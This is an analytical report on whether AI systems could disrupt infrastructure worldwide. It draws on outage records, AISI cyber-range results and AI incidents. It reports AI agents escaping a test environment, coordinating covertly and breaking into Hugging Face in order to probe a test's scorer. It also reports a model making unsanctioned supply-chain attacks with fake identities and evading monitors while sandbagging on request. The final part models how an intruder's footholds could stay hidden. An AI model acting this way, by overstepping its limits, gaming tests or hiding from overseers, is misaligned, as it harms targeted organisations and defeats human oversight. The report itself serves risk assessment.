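In 2017, the computer worm WannaCry caused an estimated $1 billion in damage, and another worm, NotPetya, caused an estimated $10 billion. NotPetya stopped Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, for a week, according to BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI risk. Both worms used exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April 2017, and both attacks had happened by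 the end of June.

Halstead and Righetti think that, with modest changes to their code, WannaCry and NotPetya could each plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it still did severe harm elsewhere.

The hard part of making a worm that could do damage on several continents is the "elite exploit" it needs. The exploit has to work without any action by the victim, give the attacker remote control with at least administrator privileges, and work against more than ten million systems. Most other attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of capabilities. A worm is therefore the more plausible route to damage on that scale for an AI system that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws but has no large organisation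 behind it.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop elite exploits within three months. When respondents assumed this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these estimates are rough at best. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. They answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti write that both dates "now appear conservative".

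The estimates leave out worms that can change their own code after release, which an AI acting alone could direct as they spread. They also leave out attacks that cause physical damage, and a worm that wipes an electricity company's office computers may never reach its industrial control systems.

Worms are also hard to confine to their intended targets. The people who released NotPetya were attacking Ukraine, but the worm also halted operations at a Danish shipping company. A worm would be a poor tool for an AI system trying to switch off particular services while keeping others running, perhaps including the data centres it ran on.

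### Failures nobody intended

Past accidents are better evidence than imagined attacks of how far a single fault can spread. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionately large because the crashed machines included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries.

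CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. People had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. About 97% of the affected computers were working again six days later. An attacker who deliberately did the same thing could also try to make the repair harder.

Electricity can fail across a wide area even faster. On 28 April 2025, Spain, Portugal and a small border region of France lost power. According to the International Energy Agency, operators had calmed swings in the power system, but the steps they took also raised the voltage. Generators then disconnected, which raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections, and the whole system collapsed within seconds.

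Most of the nearly 60 million people in the two countries had electricity again by the next morning. If the average outage lasted ten hours, the disruption was about 25 million person-days, more than 400 times as much as in Ukraine in 2015. That was still less than 4% of the disruption in GovAI's $100 billion scenario.

The blackout spread and ended quickly partly because of automatic protection, which disconnects generators and lines before they are damaged. This can pass the problem on to the rest of the grid, but it leaves most of the equipment in working order. An attacker who only triggered a cascade might therefore black out a whole country for less than a day, and would have to do something much harder to make it last a week.

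IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* describes a worldwide outage of Microsoft's email and workplace services on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft had introduced a software defect in July and had not noticed it. About 14% of the affected servers' capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason when a routine change sent them more traffic. As some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive, and full recovery took over 24 hours. Many people had trouble accessing their email, and some messages arrived late.

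On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country because its air traffic control network had become unreliable. The network's old telecommunications equipment was receiving about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, which would not be many for a busy website. A contractor had been installing a new router at a site in Arkansas. The FAA blocked connections from that site and one in Texas, which helped to stabilise the network, and allowed departures to resume at about 8.15pm Eastern time the same day.

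The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, including 9,082 by major airlines. It cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air and landed safely, so they should not be added to the number of cancellations.

Officials found no sign of an attack or an AI cause in either failure. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents, and the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Both investigations were still preliminary.

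In *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, an opinion piece for Newsweek, Rahmanan (2026) notes that the aviation failure spread to 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres. Rahmanan infers that an attacker might get the effect of breaking into many centres by overwhelming the one network they share, but acknowledges that the contractor had authorised access and that an outsider may be unable to do the same. That limitation is less reassuring if an AI system does the maintenance, since its access would be authorised too.

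### Why outages stay small, and why they might not

The variety of equipment is the best reason to doubt that a single attacker could stop infrastructure everywhere. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* counts over 7,000 power plants in the continental United States, spread across three separate grids. A plan that works at one plant may fail at another that has different equipment, different software or a more watchful engineer.

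In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 energy sites in Poland. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* reports that they wiped Windows computers and damaged some equipment beyond repair, but electricity generation continued. According to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, Poland's prime minister said the country's defences had kept the heating on for nearly 500,000 people. Thirty sites is within the "dozens to hundreds" of targets that GovAI thinks a $100 billion attack would need, so the damage evidently depends on which targets are hit as well as how many.

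The researchers cited by ThaiCERT thought the attack on Poland could have destabilised the grid and, in an extreme case, caused failures like those in Spain and Portugal. They attribute the Iberian blackout to frequency deviations, but in the IEA's more detailed account the voltage rose first and the frequency fell later. The blackout is therefore more useful as a comparison for how far a failure can spread than for how the attackers in Poland might have caused one.

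People can often keep a service going, or bring it back, without the computers that normally control it. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand. During the FAA failure, controllers used some radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked to bring the aircraft down safely. During the war in Ukraine, Russian hackers caused only short interruptions, while Russian missiles and drones brought the grid close to collapse in late 2022.

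Attackers may also prefer to hit only some targets. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), the security executive Kevin Mandia predicts a major attack on a few targets or one industry, because "it makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". Once an attacker uses a zero-day, defenders can discover and repair it. Mandia's argument applies best to a government with an enemy and a limited supply of zero-days, and is weaker for an AI system that can find new ones with little effort.

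The record so far favours the sceptics. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, though an energy official said the grid's growth was giving attackers more targets. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) uses hurricanes to question the common fear that a cyberattack would black out a country and set off riots and looting. Storms regularly leave large numbers of people without power, so we can already see how people behave in a blackout.

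Variety doesn't protect infrastructure where companies depend on the same systems. Thousands of companies that own different machines may run them all with the same operating system, security software and cloud provider. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, had little in common beyond the software they shared.

AI may also make the variety of equipment less of an obstacle. An expert needs time to learn how an unfamiliar industrial control system works, which is one reason an attack on a hundred different sites needs so many people. In August 2026, a newsletter from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI described a warning from government agencies about hackers who were testing tools against the small computers that control industrial machinery. Most of the activity was reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. The newsletter raised the concern that AI can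 reduce the expertise and time needed to make such tools. If AI reduces them enough, having a hundred kinds of equipment would protect a country much less than it does now.

*Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists fragmented regulation among the US energy system's vulnerabilities, along with the system's age and highly interconnected operation. This is compatible with the argument from variety, because different rules can leave some companies badly defended while different equipment still makes it hard to attack all of them at once. The weakest company's defenses help an attacker who wants to cause any blackout, but causing one everywhere also requires getting past the strongest.

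A large power failure spreads to other infrastructure that depends on electricity. Telephone masts, banks, hospitals and water pumps need power, and their backup batteries and generators last for a limited time. The grid also depends on some of these systems, since engineers need working telephones to restart it.

Outages also get harder to repair as they cover a larger area. After a storm, crews and spare parts come from places the storm didn't reach. In 2025, Spain used electricity from France and Morocco to help restart its grid. In a worldwide blackout, no neighbour would have power to supply, and every country would need the same transformers at once. Estimates of global recovery time based on local failures are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

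### How much of "global" is plausible

The most plausible global disruption is the loss of particular digital services for hours or days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have each caused something like this by accident. An AI system that controlled a widely used product, or had a highly advanced exploit for one, could plausibly reach computers on every continent without attacking each country separately. Electricity supplies would mostly continue, but some airports and hospitals would be seriously disrupted.

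Deliberately blacking out about 100 million people for a week would be much harder. GovAI thinks a few states may be capable of it, and the accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal shows that a grid can collapse over a wide area. But nobody has shown that an attacker could keep a grid that size down for a week.

The evidence is weakest for a worldwide blackout lasting months. An attacker would have to bring down many separate grids at about the same time, then either destroy equipment faster than people could replace it or defeat every attempt to restart. No real case comes close to this, and neither do GovAI's or Lloyd's scenarios, each of which concerns one country. That doesn't rule out such a blackout, but showing that an AI system could crash millions of office computers would be very weak evidence that it could keep the world's electricity off for months.

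## What AI systems have shown they can do

Nobody has tested whether an AI system could switch off a continent's electricity. The evidence comes from smaller tasks, mostly break-ins on simulated networks, and from a few unintended break-ins on real ones. The most useful series of tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skill of AI models since 2023.

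### The Last Ones

AISI's early tests included capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, but breaking into a company can take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best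 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A small improvement in skill at each of the 32 steps makes a big difference to how often a model finishes them all. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would finish about 30% of the time (0.963<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.30), and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but this helps explain how models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it often within a few months.

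AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a later saved version (checkpoint) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, the later one would complete at least three more attempts than the earlier one about one time in eight.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, and that a later one was much better at developing exploits. People disagreed publicly about how good Mythos Preview was partly because they were talking about different versions. A test of one version is therefore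 weak evidence about the next, even if both have the same name.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one.

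AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can do reliably, measured by how long an expert would take. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

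Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, but nobody knows by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI had no task hard enough to find its limit. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also found that capture-the-flag tasks may be getting too easy, and called for tests with active defenders.

### Zero Energy

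AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with valuable commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

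On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the numbers as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. (An unrelated technical problem cut short one other run.)

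The 5-hour figure in headlines such as News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, a detailed account of AISI's technical report, reports a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429.

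The models started on a computer connected to the company's network, without any login details. AISI gave them a goal and no advice on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also considered the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking capabilities.

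Original research of this kind makes a hidden ability more plausible, because a model that invents methods may be able to do things nobody has thought to test for. If a model could only follow known methods, its developers could in principle list them and test the model on each one.

The biggest limitation is that no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or removed the intruder, although protection software ran automatically. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in remarks reported by Infosecurity Magazine that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. To keep secret access to a hundred companies, an AI system might have to evade a hundred such teams for months.

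AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outer computers first, but a badly configured router let them skip this step and reach protected internal systems. Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence that the models can break into a network from outside, though it is a good test of what they can do once inside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The goal was also narrow. The models had to recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. That would be a serious breach for the fictional company, but the models didn't have to work out which computers kept a service running, shut those computers down, or stop anyone from restoring them.

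The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later. But many real networks may be less secure than this one. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

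AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards don't remove the skill, and they may do less to prevent misuse in 2027, when Haigh expects similar skill in open-weight models, which anyone can download.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but that doesn't prove it always would. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. Every run was against the same network, so the results don't show how many others it could break into.

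### Flaws in real software

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in real software, which is more direct evidence than a simulated break-in. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this the model's most significant advance. It notes that a serious flaw in widely used software, such as the one in Log4j in 2021, can put millions of systems at risk overnight.

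OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, can also find zero-days and develop exploits for them. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, provides some independent evidence in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes its tests on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

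Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for AI models. In separate tests that require a model to carry out a whole attack and recover from its mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

Models can do much worse on recent flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones during training. The 39% is the more relevant figure for zero-days (unpublished flaws), because a model can't have seen them described during training.

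This skill matters most for worms, which need an exceptional exploit but no large organisation. None of these results shows a model producing such an exploit, but a model that finds thousands of flaws has many chances to find a suitable flaw.

### Power and water systems

AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

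In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary computers. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, the newer checkpoint became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower is small and undefended, and the model starts inside it. An AI model can attack simulated industrial controls, but stopping a real power station while its engineers try to keep it running would be much harder.

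In the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Sabin (2026) reports on a study by the cybersecurity company Frenos. Researchers gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to achieve particular objectives. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan, and three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts at these.

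The other results are harder to interpret. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did slightly better, at 36.2%, while the best American one succeeded in 5.2%. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model had 252, so luck can't explain gaps this large. Some of the models may have refused to help, but this is difficult for others to check because Frenos didn't name the models it tested.

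Frenos sells cybersecurity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that attacks are getting easier, and independent researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the 90% figure. The models also planned attacks without carrying them out, and a sensible plan can fail if, for example, an engineer has replaced a controller without updating the documents. Frenos's chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, thought better software around the models could have improved their performance.

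Sabin also notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial systems even when an attack fails. A clumsy AI agent might therefore cause an outage at a water company without being able to cause one on purpose. This sensitivity is a problem for an attacker who needs to stay hidden at many sites until a chosen moment, because a mistake at one site could alert its operators.

### The attack on Hugging Face

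In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking challenge, with their safeguards reduced. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, they broke out of the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They used stolen login details and software flaws to get into part of the company's live systems. (OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was not involved.)

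OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

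OpenAI initially said the models attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that the models seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In both accounts, the models were trying to do well on the test, not to shut Hugging Face down.

Xbow, whose AI agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission, described a smaller case in which it forgot to switch on its safety guardrails during a laboratory test. Its agent broke into a system, stole login details and used them to explore the target's internal messaging service and cloud accounts.

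The target of the Hugging Face attack, unlike AISI's ranges, was a system that a company was running and defending. The attack shows that AI agents can sometimes get into such a target from a test environment meant to contain them. But Hugging Face discovered the attack within days, so the attack is poor evidence that agents could keep their access secret for long.

### Many agents, many targets

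GovAI found that the main obstacle to a $100 billion grid attack was the need to coordinate many capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets. The attack on Hugging Face may seem to remove that obstacle. If 700 agents can organise themselves on a message board, perhaps a few thousand could attack a power grid.

AI agents could supply a lot of labour. An operation at the second-highest level on RAND's hacking scale needs about 100 experienced people for a year, or 200,000 hours if each works 2,000. If all 700 agents had worked without a break for three days, they would have put in 50,400 hours, about a quarter of that total. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, about $11 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost roughly $2.2 million, well within RAND's $10 million limit for an operation at that level.

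This calculation uses assumptions that favor the agents. Many probably spent much less than three days on the attack, and an agent may accomplish far less in an hour than an expert would. Still, a shortage of skilled people seems to offer much weaker protection than it did a few years ago. Agents may not need to communicate to share work, since RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress on the same target.

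But the 700 agents were all attacking one company, Hugging Face, so whatever one of them learned could immediately help the others. Equipment on a power grid varies from site to site, so much less of what they learned would carry over. With more agents, a separate group can study each site, but having more agents doesn't get them into the sites or hide them once they are inside.

The agents would also have to act at the right time. On Hugging Face, an agent could join late or fail without stopping the attack. In a grid attack, if some agents act a day early, operators elsewhere have a day to disconnect their equipment. Agents on an improvised message board could presumably agree on a time, but nobody has seen them break into many organisations, wait, and then act together.

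An attacker might avoid much of this coordination with a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with a product or service that the targets already trust. One such attack could reach thousands of organisations, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, when asked only to complete a hacking test, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers.

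Another AI model simulated everything in those tests, including the responses to GPT-6 Astra's actions, so the tests can't show how often the attacks would work on real developers. But AISI notes that AI systems had already carried out supply-chain attacks on real targets during other hacking tests. For digital services that share a supplier, a supply-chain attack is more worrying than agents sent to each company separately, though it helps less against a power grid, where the equipment varies.

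The Hugging Face attack therefore makes coordination less of an obstacle, mainly by making skilled labour cheaper. Attackers would still have to get into many different sites, stay hidden, and act at all of them at once.

### Requirements for a large attack

In the table, "shown" means an AI system has met the requirement at least once, even if only in a simulation. "Partly shown" means the evidence covers an easier version of the requirement. "Not shown" means none of the results above meets it, though an AI system might still be able to.

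| Requirement | Status | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a well-secured company network from inside | Shown | Both Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy in every completed run, without human defenders |
| Finding unknown flaws in widely used software | Shown | Mythos Preview found thousands, including some in every major operating system |
| Getting into a defended organisation from outside | Partly shown | Agents entered part of Hugging Face's live systems, but this was one company |
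| Attacking industrial control systems | Partly shown | Mythos Preview finished AISI's Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and Frenos tested only plans |
| Coordinating hundreds of agents | Partly shown | METR found about 700 agents in one attack, all against the same company |
| Making an exploit for a worm that could hit over ten million systems | Not shown | Models can find and exploit flaws, but a worm needs an unusually powerful exploit |
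| Evading capable security teams for months | Not shown | AISI's ranges had no such teams, and Hugging Face disclosed its attack within days |
| Holding access to dozens or hundreds of sites and acting at once | Not shown | No test or incident above involved this |
| Keeping electricity or other services from coming back | Not shown | The ranges ended once the model had taken control or completed its attack |

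## Whether such an ability could stay secret

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems within days. An AI system that could disable global infrastructure might have to avoid discovery for years, and how hard that would be depends on who it must hide from.

Hiding such an ability from the public is easiest, since governments and companies already keep many software flaws secret. Infrastructure operators can monitor their own networks, but they have sometimes failed to notice intruders for years. Hiding it from the developer is harder, because the developer trains and tests the model and usually owns the computers that run it.

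An ability can be secret from everyone even when people know all its parts. OpenAI may know that its model is very good at hacking, and a telephone company may know that the model manages its network, without anyone at either company working out what the model could do to telephone services in general.

### Four forms of secrecy

| Form | Why nobody knows | Does it need deception? |
|---|---|---|
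| Untested skill | Nobody has run a hard enough test, or the right kind | No |
| Withheld skill | The model does worse in tests than it could | Yes |
| Secret access | The system gets into networks, or learns of flaws, and doesn't report it | Usually |
| Unadded access | Many people openly gave the system some access, and nobody has worked out the total | No |

An untested skill is the most ordinary of these. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, so they always find out some time after it gains a skill. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra could probably have solved Zero Energy before AISI ran the test, but nobody could be sure until then. The same is probably true of other things it can do now. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding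 the model could each improve its results, according to Help Net Security.

Withheld skill requires sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring. The model could then underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage. This is good evidence that the model can sandbag and poor evidence that it does, because the researchers had asked for it. In OpenAI's broader tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. (The next section covers how testers deal with sandbagging.)

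To keep its access secret, a system has to hide what it has done, which might include stealing a password, or finding a flaw and leaving it out of a report. Such actions can leave traces on other people's computers, while an unused skill leaves none.

Such an ability could stay secret without any wrongdoing. Suppose 300 water companies each allow the same AI model to adjust their pumps. Each company knows what it has allowed and has good reasons for it. The developer knows who its customers are, but perhaps not what each has connected. The model can now affect the water supply of 300 districts, and this is secret only because nobody has listed all the systems it can access.

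AISI made a milder mistake of this kind in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet. As the models became more skilled, the same permission let them do much more.

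An AI could have this ability without anyone knowing, and without deceiving anyone, if nobody had tested the relevant skills or added up everything it had access to. This makes secrecy more plausible than if it required the AI to scheme. But one good test and one complete list of the AI's permissions might be enough to reveal the ability.

### Secrets that people have kept

The best evidence about secret access comes from human hackers. US agencies say the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of their networks for at least five years.

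The hackers did very little with this access beyond exploring the networks and coming back over the years to renew their stolen passwords. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. The group had mostly reached office networks, but in one confirmed case it had got into a control system and could have moved to a second.

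This is prepared access held for years without an attack, which is close to what people fear from an AI system. In March 2026, after the advisory, McDonnell reported that Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, thought hackers had probably already entered infrastructure operators' office networks and were waiting there. Some of the electricity companies that serve military bases rely on a single IT worker to keep foreign governments out.

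Volt Typhoon shows that operators can miss an intruder for five years, but the hackers knew about the intrusion, and so presumably did the people who gave them orders. We know about Volt Typhoon only because somebody found it. Advisories can't include intruders nobody has found, so the known cases may make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

The second precedent involves software that many organisations share. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute improvements, and over the next two years gained enough of the maintainer's trust to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that could have given its owner control of a very large number of servers.

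Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance. While measuring the speed of unrelated software, he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should. He looked into the delay and announced his finding on 29 March, before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted the affected release.

The preparations for the backdoor went unnoticed for more than two years, but the backdoor itself was discovered after about five weeks. Freund was lucky to find it, and he might easily have ignored a half-second delay. But when a program runs on millions of computers, millions of people have a chance to notice something wrong, so an attacker who hides a backdoor in such a program shouldn't count on it staying secret.

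Unlike human hackers, an AI system would have no colleagues who might leak its secrets, as someone leaked the NSA's exploits before WannaCry. But hackers choose their own computers, while an AI model normally runs on its developer's. Staff there can record everything it writes and every tool it uses, though they may not read the records.

### How long a software flaw stays secret

An AI system could also know of software flaws without entering anyone's network. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied how long such knowledge stays secret. RAND had obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group of vulnerability researchers. More than half of the exploits were still unknown to the public.

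The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery. Ablon and Bogart gave a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years, which must be the uncertainty in the average, because individual exploits varied far more. A quarter lasted no longer than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted a long life, though the sample may have been too small to show a pattern.

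In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed an estimated 5.7% or so of the flaws in the group's stock. Over the whole 14 years, they disclosed about 40%. Exploits that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people already knew about them.

If an AI system kept a list of 200 software flaws and programmers found and repaired 5.7% of them a year, it would lose about 11 in the first year. These losses wouldn't expose the system, because finding and repairing a flaw doesn't show a programmer that anyone else knew about it.

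### The more footholds, the worse the secret

A foothold inside somebody's network is different, since a security team that finds one knows that it has an intruder. The previous sections described an attack on a power grid that might need access to dozens or hundreds of sites. Suppose that each foothold has a 2% chance of discovery in a year, that the chances are independent, and that one discovery exposes all the others. The chance that the secret survives a year with *n* footholds is then:

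P(secret survives) = 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>

Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *n* × *t*.

| Footholds | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |
| 50 | 92% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 71% | 2% | Practically zero |

An intruder can expect to keep a single foothold secret for years, but would be very lucky to keep 200 secret for even one year. An even chance of doing so would require a yearly risk of discovery of about 0.35% at each site. Most of the risk comes from waiting, so an AI system that collected its footholds quickly and used them within a month would be much more likely to avoid discovery than one that held them indefinitely without using them.

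The 2% is an assumption, and it may be too low. Some of Volt Typhoon's footholds lasted five years, but that is weak evidence about the yearly risk of discovery, because even at 20% a year, about a third of footholds would last that long. At that rate, 50 footholds would have almost no chance of all staying hidden for a year.

One discovery would not necessarily expose everything. US agencies and their partners first disclosed Volt Typhoon's activity in May 2023, which helped reveal the rest, but they determined only later that it was part of a broader campaign. A company that finds an intruder may also clean its computers and tell nobody, or blame an ordinary criminal. People could therefore discover several footholds before anyone suspected that an AI system had the ability to attack on a global scale.

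The most important assumption is that each site's chance of finding a foothold is independent of the others. One intruder would probably use similar methods at every site, so its footholds would be either all hard to spot or all easy. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a security company works out how to recognise the intruder. If it does, each site has a 20% chance of finding its foothold, and if it doesn't, no site finds anything. Each site's chance of discovery is still 2%, but the chance that nobody finds any of 50 footholds is now 90%, compared with 36% if discoveries were independent. With 200 footholds, it is still 90%.

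Similar methods therefore make a large secret much more likely to last the year, but also much more likely to be exposed completely if it doesn't. Copies of one AI model would probably resemble each other more than a hundred human hackers would, so the table's estimate of the intruder's chances is too low, perhaps by a lot.

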